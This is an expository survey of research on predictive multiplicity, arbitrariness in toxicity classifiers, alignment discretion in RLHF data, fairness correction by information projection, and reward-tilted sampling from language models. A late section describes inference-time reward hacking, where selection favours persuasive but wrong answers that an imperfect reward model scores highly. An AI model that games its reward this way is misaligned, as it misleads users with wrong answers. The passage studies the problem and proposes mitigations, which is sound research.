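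Auditing for this disagreement between models is feasible. With 5,000 retrained models, the estimate of how much they disagree about one person is off by at most 0.08 with 95% confidence. For 1,000 people at once, the limit is 0.13. Telling a doctor that a particular prediction is unstable is harder, because the warning can leak information about the training data. Kulynych and colleagues leave this problem open. They advise developers to audit before deployment and, where disagreement is high, to consider whether to use the model at all.

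### Whether arbitrariness is a wrong

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argue that an arbitrary decision need not wrong anyone by itself. In their view, the harm comes when many institutions rely on the same system, so that a person refused once is refused everywhere. They call such a system an "algorithmic leviathan".

If three banks each train their own private model at the higher noise level, each has a 31% probability of refusing Ana, and the probability that all three refuse her is about 3%. If the banks instead buy one model to share, that probability rises to 31%, because the banks can no longer disagree and one unlucky draw is enough for all three to refuse her.

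Kulynych and colleagues reply that this protection helps little in medicine. A second model that contradicts the first doesn't give a patient another chance, and it may delay treatment or lead to treatment of a healthy person. They add that people are better off knowing how unstable a prediction is, whichever side is right. The reply is convincing for diagnosis, where there is a correct answer and everyone wants it. It does little to answer Creel and Hellman on loans or jobs, where a person can apply elsewhere.

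Another defence is that random choice can be fair. If several candidates are equally qualified, a lottery treats them alike, whereas hiring in alphabetical order always favours the same people. Kulynych and colleagues answer that with private training, the lottery happens only once. The model is fixed after training, so anyone it happens to disfavour loses every time, as with alphabetical order. An employer who wanted a lottery would have to draw again for each decision.

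They also doubt that multiplicity from privacy noise offers the opportunity that Black, Raghavan and Barocas describe. A developer who trains many private models and keeps the fairest uses the data again, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Without that selection, the developer gets a fairer model only by chance.

### Content moderation

A large platform is close to the case that worries Creel and Hellman, because one company's models may judge the posts of billions of people. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Vieira Machado and colleagues tested how much such judgments depend on the random seed. Juan Felipe Gomez, then in Harvard's physics department, and Caio Vieira Machado, then a law researcher at Oxford and São Paulo, shared first authorship with Lucas Monteiro Paes. Calmon led the project.

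The team took the most accurate of the popular toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and retrained it 40 times, changing only the random seed. They kept the 35 versions whose error fell within a statistical margin that Monteiro Paes and Calmon had worked out in 2023. They tested these versions on four collections of toxic and harmless statements, and for 34% of the statements, at least two versions disagreed. The figure was 24% for the 16 versions they kept of a second classifier.

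Gomez and colleagues compare this to a judge who flips a coin in a third of all cases, but the comparison overstates how arbitrary the classifiers are. A statement counts as arbitrary if even one version classifies it differently from the rest, and any two versions of the first classifier disagreed about only 8.3% of statements. When the versions did not all agree, about five of the 35 were in the minority on average. The original classifier also did poorly on three of the four collections, classifying only 58% to 68% of their statements correctly. The fourth collection is stronger evidence of arbitrariness, because the classifier was 83% accurate on it and the retrained versions still disagreed about 29% of statements.

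Disagreement varied with the group a statement attacked. For the first classifier, 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements got conflicting decisions, compared with around 30% of statements attacking women or men. For the second, the rate for racist statements was more than twice the rate for statements attacking women or men. This suggests that some groups get less consistent protection from abuse. Because the statements are grouped by target rather than by writer, the figures don't show whose posts a platform would wrongly remove.

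Retraining adds arbitrariness beyond the disagreement among the people who labelled the training data. The team tested this on two datasets with several human labels per statement. The models' outputs conflicted more where people disagreed, but they also conflicted on statements that every person had labelled the same way.

The legal argument rests on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with 173 parties that allows limits on speech only if the law provides for them and they are necessary. Gomez and colleagues argue that a removal that depends on a random seed follows no rule, and that this violates due process even when the removal is correct. The user can't challenge the removal on that ground, because nobody can detect multiplicity by examining one model. The researchers concede that the treaty binds states and reaches companies only indirectly.

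They would let platforms keep using automated moderation, but ask them to disclose arbitrary decisions, measure how these decisions affect each group, and use more human review for sensitive subjects. Their experiments cover only yes-or-no toxicity labels, while platforms also restrict a post's reach or attach warnings. The classifiers derive from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, so the percentages may not hold for today's far larger models.

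The same concerns reached the G20 through a policy brief from T20 Brasil, the forum of think tanks attached to Brazil's 2024 presidency. The brief lists predictive multiplicity among its keywords and recommends systematic human appeal and review to remedy arbitrariness and bias. It also warns that discrimination grows when the same systems operate everywhere, and that developers in richer countries overlook the laws and populations of poorer ones. Human review would probably help most with posts that are easy for people to judge but hard for models to classify.

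### Alignment discretion

Chatbot developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers also write principles, such as "avoid harm" and "be helpful", and have a language model judge answers against them. When principles conflict, the person or model comparing the answers decides which principle takes priority, and the dataset records only which answer was chosen.

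Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom *alignment discretion* in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. Mayrink Verdun, Monteiro Paes, Machado and Calmon wrote the paper with Maarten Buyl of Ghent University and Hadi Khalaf of Harvard. They first ask which of two answers, if either, each principle favours. If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, there is *consensus*. If two principles favour different answers, there is *conflict*. If no principle favours either answer, there is *indifference*, and the annotator's choice has no stated basis.

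One example comes from a dataset that Anthropic released for training harmless chatbots. A user with no work experience wants to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One answer asks whether the résumé is bad because the user hasn't done the things it claims, and the other offers to help fix the résumé. "Avoid professional advice" and "prioritize common good" favour the question, while "be helpful" and "be non-threatening" favour the offer. The human annotator and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the question, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer. The annotator's choice counts as a win for each of the first two principles over each of the other two.

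Over many such cases, the share of conflicts that principle $c$ wins against $c'$ is its *supremacy*,

$$PS_{c>c'}=\Pr(\text{annotator sides with } c \mid c \text{ and } c' \text{ conflict}).$$

Buyl and colleagues use these shares to rank the principles, as chess ratings use game results to rank players. The *discretion discrepancy* between two annotators is the proportion of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite order, which is roughly 50% for unrelated rankings. *Discretion arbitrariness* is how often an annotator goes against a consensus.

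They applied these measures to 2,354 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and 16,422 from one by researchers at Peking University (PKU). The 21 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to gather principles from the public. They used GPT-4o to determine which answer each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs.

| Annotator | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data | Discrepancy with humans, Anthropic data | Discrepancy with humans, PKU data |
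|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 29% | 14% | – | – |
| Two reward models trained on the data | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 7% | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 16% |
| Llama-3 8B after RLHF | 67% | 50% | 71% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B after RLHF | 9% | 60% | 44% | 48% |

On Anthropic's data, people ranked rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty highest, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech low, which is unsurprising in a dataset about avoiding harm. No principle won every conflict. The three commercial models mostly ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest.

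The human figure of 29% needs careful interpretation, because "arbitrary" here means contrary to the principles, whereas in the earlier papers it meant dependent on a choice such as a seed. Anthropic had largely let its annotators follow their own intuitions, so they were departing from principles they had never been given. GPT-4o's near-perfect record shows only that its judgments are consistent with each other, as Buyl and colleagues point out, and some of the human "arbitrariness" may come from GPT-4o's misreading. None of the 21 principles mentions honesty, the most obvious reason not to help with a false résumé, so an annotator who chose an answer because it was honest could look arbitrary.

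The reward models reproduced human priorities fairly well. Buyl and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that RLHF may fail to pass those priorities on to the language model. The evidence for this is weak. They asked each model which of two answers was better, but RLHF trains a model to write answers, not to compare them. Even before RLHF, Llama-3 went against consensus in 66% of cases on Anthropic's data, which is worse than guessing, so the test may show little about its priorities.

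Buyl and colleagues' comparison with courts is more persuasive. Judges also apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw, and legal theorists accept that they need discretion to do it. But judges work within an established framework, and precedent builds up case by case, which leaves time for review and correction. Buyl and colleagues liken current practice to a "kangaroo court". An annotator records no reasons, and a model can repeat the resulting judgment in millions of conversations at once.

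They consider discretion unavoidable, and do not ask developers to abolish it or to rely on a longer list of principles, which would settle some cases but create conflicts in others. They want datasets that record difficult choices and the reasons for them, and published measures of discretion in the documentation of datasets and models. They also call for reward models that capture how people weigh principles, and for reliable ways to transfer that weighting to language models. They want people to be able to review how a model applies its principles, and developers to have a process for correcting it. Harvard SEAS's *SEAS Researchers Expose Hidden “Alignment Discretion” Shaping AI Behavior* directs the same demands to both regulators and developers, and reports that the work won the best paper award at the New England NLP Meeting Series.

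## Information projection, from fair classifiers to language models

Calmon's group has also built a fairness correction. It takes a trained classifier and a set of fairness constraints, and finds the closest classifier that satisfies them. The correction only reweights the classifier's scores, without retraining the model. The underlying technique, information projection, long predates research on fair machine learning. The mathematician Imre Csiszár worked out its geometry in 1975.

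### Projecting a classifier

Csiszár projected one probability distribution at a time, but a classifier produces a different distribution for each person it scores. Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues (2020), in *Model Projection*, therefore looked for the fair classifier that changes people's scores least on average. If $y(x)$ stands for the original scores of someone with features $x$, and $h(x)$ for the corrected ones, the problem is

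$$\min_h\;\mathbb E\big[D(h(X)\,\|\,y(X))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E[G(X)\,h(X)]\le 0.$$

Each row of the matrix $G(X)$ encodes one fairness constraint. A constraint can be written as a row because a group's acceptance rate is an average of its members' scores, so a limit on the gap between groups is a linear inequality. With five groups and five possible grades, requiring equal acceptance rates takes 50 rows, and requiring equal error rates takes 250.

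The search looks hopeless at first, since $h$ can take a different value for every possible person. But Alghamdi and his co-authors proved that the solution depends on only one number per constraint, a multiplier $\lambda_k\ge 0$. At the optimum, $\log(h_j/y_j)$ plus the constraints weighted by their multipliers must come to the same constant for every class $j$. Solving for $h_j$ gives

$$h_j(x)=\frac{y_j(x)\,e^{v_j(x)}}{\sum_i y_i(x)\,e^{v_i(x)}},\qquad v(x)=-G(x)^{\top}\lambda^*.$$

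The best multipliers $\lambda^*$ minimise the average of $\log\sum_i y_i(X)e^{v_i(X)}$. This is a convex problem that standard methods can solve. Information theorists call this exponential reweighting a *tilt*.

Suppose half of the bank's applicants are men, every man has a 0.6 score for repaying, every woman has 0.4, and the bank wants the two averages to be equal. The tilt divides the men's score for repaying by 1.5. Their scores for repaying and not repaying go from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.4, which normalise to 0.5 and 0.5. For women, the tilt multiplies the score for repaying by 1.5, which also gives 0.5 and 0.5 after normalising. The multiplier is $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. If the men's scores varied, the same factor would apply to every man, so their ranking among themselves would not change. A man with a score of 0.9, for example, would move to about 0.86 after normalising.

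If the bank doesn't record sex, it has to predict sex from other features, and the factor then depends on the prediction. With the same multiplier, someone with an 80% chance of being a man would have their score for repaying divided by 1.28 instead of 1.5. The method therefore needs two good classifiers, one for the outcome and one for the group. Both must be well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the people given an 80% chance of being men should be men. *Model Projection* left open how errors in these classifiers affect the result.

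Heinrich Jiang and Ofir Nachum had published the exponential formula in fairness research in 2019, but without an explicit way to find the best multipliers. Dennis Wei, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Calmon had solved a version of the problem for two classes and two groups, using a different divergence. *Model Projection* brought these cases into one theory that covers any number of classes and a wide range of divergences, each with its own reweighting function in place of the exponential.

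### An algorithm for large datasets

The theory assumes that the exact distribution of the data is known, which is never true in practice. *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* (Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) introduced FairProjection, an algorithm that works with finite samples instead. It uses ADMM, a standard method for splitting one large optimisation problem into many small ones. In each round, the algorithm solves a small problem for every person in the data, adds up the results and uses the totals to update the shared multipliers. The small problems don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can solve them simultaneously. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the total running time grows only slightly faster than the number of people.

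The title refers to two small American datasets, on incomes and reoffending, that fairness researchers have used so often that results on them are weak evidence about other settings. The team prepared a much larger dataset from the 2020 results of ENEM, the Brazilian entrance exam that the group later used to study arbitrariness. It covers about 1.4 million candidates and has 139 features, including questionnaire answers about their circumstances, such as whether they own a computer. The classifiers predict the humanities score, which the team divided into two or five classes.

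On data about American high-school students, FairProjection cut the gap in error rates between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An older method that forces the error rates to be equal narrowed the gap further but lowered accuracy by four points. The strongest competitor, Reduction, retrains the classifier repeatedly under changing penalties and was about as fair and accurate as FairProjection.

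FairProjection's main advantage over Reduction is speed. On the full Brazilian dataset, Reduction took 224 minutes and FairProjection took under 12, most of which went into training the original classifier. The correction itself took 1.6 minutes, compared with 25 when the computer processed people one at a time. Three other methods finished in five to eight minutes, but each offers only one compromise between fairness and accuracy, while FairProjection lets the developer choose how strictly to enforce fairness.

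In the five-class results, FairProjection reduced the gap with very little loss of accuracy. This is less impressive than it looks because the original classifier had little accuracy to lose. It was right only 34% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

The guarantee covers only scores, not decisions made by applying a cutoff to them. If every man scores 0.51 and the women are split evenly between 0.9 and 0.12, both groups average 0.51. But a cutoff of 0.5 would accept all of the men and only half of the women. Performance may also get worse with more groups, classes and constraints, because each combination has fewer examples. The method controls only group statistics, so it does not prevent the arbitrary individual decisions that fairness corrections can introduce.

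### Wang's work after Harvard

After moving to IBM, Hao Wang studied how much any fairness correction could achieve. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023), he, Rui Gao of the University of Texas at Austin, Luxi He and Calmon estimated the highest accuracy a classifier could reach on given data without exceeding a fairness limit. They call a model's shortfall from this ceiling *epistemic* discrimination, which results from the developer's choices. *Aleatoric* discrimination comes from the data, and no choice of model can remove it.

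Wang and colleagues search over tables that give the probability of each decision for each group and true outcome, rather than over all classifiers. With two groups and two outcomes, a table has only eight entries. But most tables are impossible to achieve. For example, no classifier can accept everyone who will repay and refuse everyone who won't if the features don't separate the two kinds of applicant. To rule out the impossible tables, they use a theorem from the 1950s by the statistician David Blackwell about when one experiment is more informative than another. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the condition from the theorem that the current best table violates most and solves the problem again, which gradually lowers the estimated ceiling on accuracy. Without these conditions, the estimate was useless because it was close to 100% whatever the fairness limit.

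On the income and reoffending data, FairProjection and Reduction both came close to the ceiling, even though the team turned FairProjection's scores into decisions with a cutoff. This leaves little room for new corrections to do better on these datasets. The test was favourable, however, because the team trained and evaluated the classifiers on the same data to exclude sampling error.

Missing data lowers the highest accuracy a classifier can reach under the fairness rule. The team erased 10% of the feature values for men and up to 70% for women, then filled the gaps with the most common value. Predictions for women became less accurate, and because the fairness rule requires similar performance for both groups, overall accuracy fell too. In such cases, collecting better data would help more than a better correction. Wang and colleagues' method maximises accuracy under constraints, and they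 use information projection only in one of the corrections they test.

Another 2023 paper, which Wang wrote with IBM colleagues and without Calmon, does use projection. *Post-processing Private Synthetic Data for Improving Utility on Selected Measures* deals with artificial records whose statistics don't match the real data closely enough for a particular user. Wang and his co-authors measure the statistics that user needs on the real data, adding noise for privacy. They then find, among the distributions that match these measurements within a tolerance, the one closest to the synthetic distribution in KL divergence. The solution is again an exponential tilt, which gives each synthetic record a weight for resampling. If 60% of the synthetic people own a home and the noisy real figure is 50%, the weights reduce homeowners relative to everyone else by a factor of 1.5, as in the loan example.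 The constraints concern usefulness instead of fairness. Of the papers that former members wrote without Calmon, this one is mathematically closest to FairProjection, though Wang could have taken the technique directly from Csiszár.

### Related corrections at Harvard

Alghamdi and Long returned to correcting classifiers in 2025, this time for groups that nobody has listed in advance. Long, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, aim for a classifier whose errors are uncorrelated with any function in a very large class. They estimate how wrong the model is about each person from its errors on similar people, then solve

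$$\min_g\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|\mathbb E[c^*(X)(g(X)-Y)]\big|\le\alpha,$$

where $f$ is the original score, $g$ the corrected one, $Y$ the true outcome and $c^*$ the estimated pattern of errors. The solution adds a multiple of $c^*$ to the score and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the model scores people like Ana 0.2 too low and the multiple is 0.5, her score rises from 0.62 to 0.72.

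This is a projection in squared distance, not an information projection, so it adds to scores, whereas FairProjection multiplies them. *Kernel Multiaccuracy* cites *Beyond Adult and COMPAS* as an example of correcting a model after training. In tests on American census data, the method brought the remaining error below the target of 0.01 in most cases without making predictions worse. But there is no proof that a single correction is enough for the flexible similarity measure used in these tests.

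The group's work on image search has less in common with projection. In 2015, women made up 10% of Google's top 100 image results for "CEO", although 28% of American chief executives were women. In *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval*, Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2024) select the images most similar to a query while limiting the gap between the results and a reference population on every one of many statistics. They first solve a linear programme, then look for the statistic with the largest remaining gap, add a constraint on it and solve again.

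They tested this on a collection of face photographs, retrieving 50 images for each of ten occupations. Ordinary search returned 68% men, with Indian men making up 21% of the results and Indian women 3%. When the reference population was balanced, the new method returned exactly half men and 20% from each of five racial categories. Combinations of sex and race were less even, ranging from 7% to 13% when perfect balance would be 10%. The method maximises similarity rather than minimising a divergence, so it isn't a projection of the scores, but like FairProjection it optimises under linear constraints on group averages.

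### Use and parallel work elsewhere

Researchers at Ghent University in Belgium turned the projection into a training penalty. *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (2021) applies the idea to models that predict links in a network, such as friendships. At intervals during training, the method finds the closest fair model and penalises the current model for its distance from that one. *fairret* (2023) extends such penalties to ordinary classifiers and credits the 2020 paper by Alghamdi and his co-authors with projecting scores onto the fair set. Developers lose FairProjection's main convenience because they have to train the model with the penalty, but the trained model needs no separate correction. Maarten Buyl, the first author of both Ghent papers, later worked with Calmon's group on alignment discretion.

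Other researchers had a similar idea at about the same time as *Model Projection*. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) looks for the closest fair predictor of a numerical quantity. Like *Model Projection*, it corrects the output of an existing model, but instead of KL divergence it uses optimal transport, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

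### Tilting a language model

A language model assigns a probability $P(a)$ to each possible answer $a$ to a prompt. Suppose a developer has a reward model that gives the answer a score $r(a)$, and wants higher rewards without moving too far from the original model. A common way to state this is to find the distribution $Q$ that maximises the expected reward minus a penalty $\beta D(Q\,\|\,P)$. The solution is

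$$Q(a)=\frac{P(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b P(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}}.$$

This has the same form as the fair classifier, with $r/\beta$ in place of $v$. $Q$ is also an information projection, since it is the closest distribution to $P$ among those with at least as high an expected reward as $Q$. The shared form does not prove that the fairness work influenced the group's research on alignment. These exponential tilts follow from Csiszár's results, and language model researchers use them widely.

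Suppose a model gives a vague answer with probability 0.8 and a helpful one with probability 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. The tilt raises the probability of the helpful answer to 0.40 with $\beta=1$ and to 0.65 with $\beta=0.5$. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over in the denominator, so developers often use *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward. With ten draws, the probability of getting the helpful answer is 0.89, and the only way to reduce the effect is to draw fewer answers.

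*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), by Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling, Lakkaraju and Calmon, offers finer control. The method also draws $n$ answers, but then picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. As $n$ grows with $\beta$ fixed, the result approaches the ideal tilt. In the example with $\beta=1$, the helpful answer appears 27% of the time with two draws and 37% with ten, approaching 40% as more are drawn.

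Pushing harder toward the reward can make answers worse, because reward models make mistakes. Suppose 89% of a model's answers are mediocre and worth 0, 10% are good and worth 1, and 1% are persuasive but wrong and worth −1, but the reward model ranks the wrong ones highest. With one draw, the average true value is 0.09. Keeping the highest-ranked of 16 draws raises it to 0.55, because the draws are likely to include a good answer. With 100 draws it falls to −0.27, because they usually include a wrong answer as well. Researchers call this decline *reward hacking*.

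Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that this rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. They also proposed Best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution and keeps the best one. It comes very close to the ideal trade-off between reward and KL divergence without computing the tilt. Their algorithm HedgeTune looks for the setting at which the true reward peaks. Finding that setting requires some evidence of the answers' real quality, because the reward model's own scores keep rising past it. In the experiments, limiting how strongly selection favored high scores reduced reward hacking and took little computation.

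Researchers outside the group have also studied this problem. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) examines how much an imperfect reward model limits such methods, and whether a better algorithm could keep improving as it draws more answers.

Hsu took up this problem at JPMorgan, without Calmon. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) argue that best-of-n relies too much on high rewards, while methods that rely on them less can miss exceptionally good answers. Their method adjusts this reliance for each prompt. It uses the Hill estimator, which divides each of the highest rewards by a reference value just below them and averages the logarithms of the results. If the top three rewards are 8, 4 and 2 and the next is 1, the estimate is 1.39. If the top three are 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 instead, it is 0.18. The first case has a much heavier tail, with a few rewards far above the rest. Those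 rewards may come from excellent answers or from errors in the reward model.

Best-of-Tails then adjusts its selection rule through the Tsallis divergence, a family that includes KL as a special case. Other members of the family replace the exponential in the tilt with a power. *Model Projection* described the same kind of substitution for classifiers, although its theorem excludes members of the family that can reduce an answer's probability to zero. Best-of-Tails did better than methods with a fixed level of caution in tests on mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences, across a range of language and reward models.
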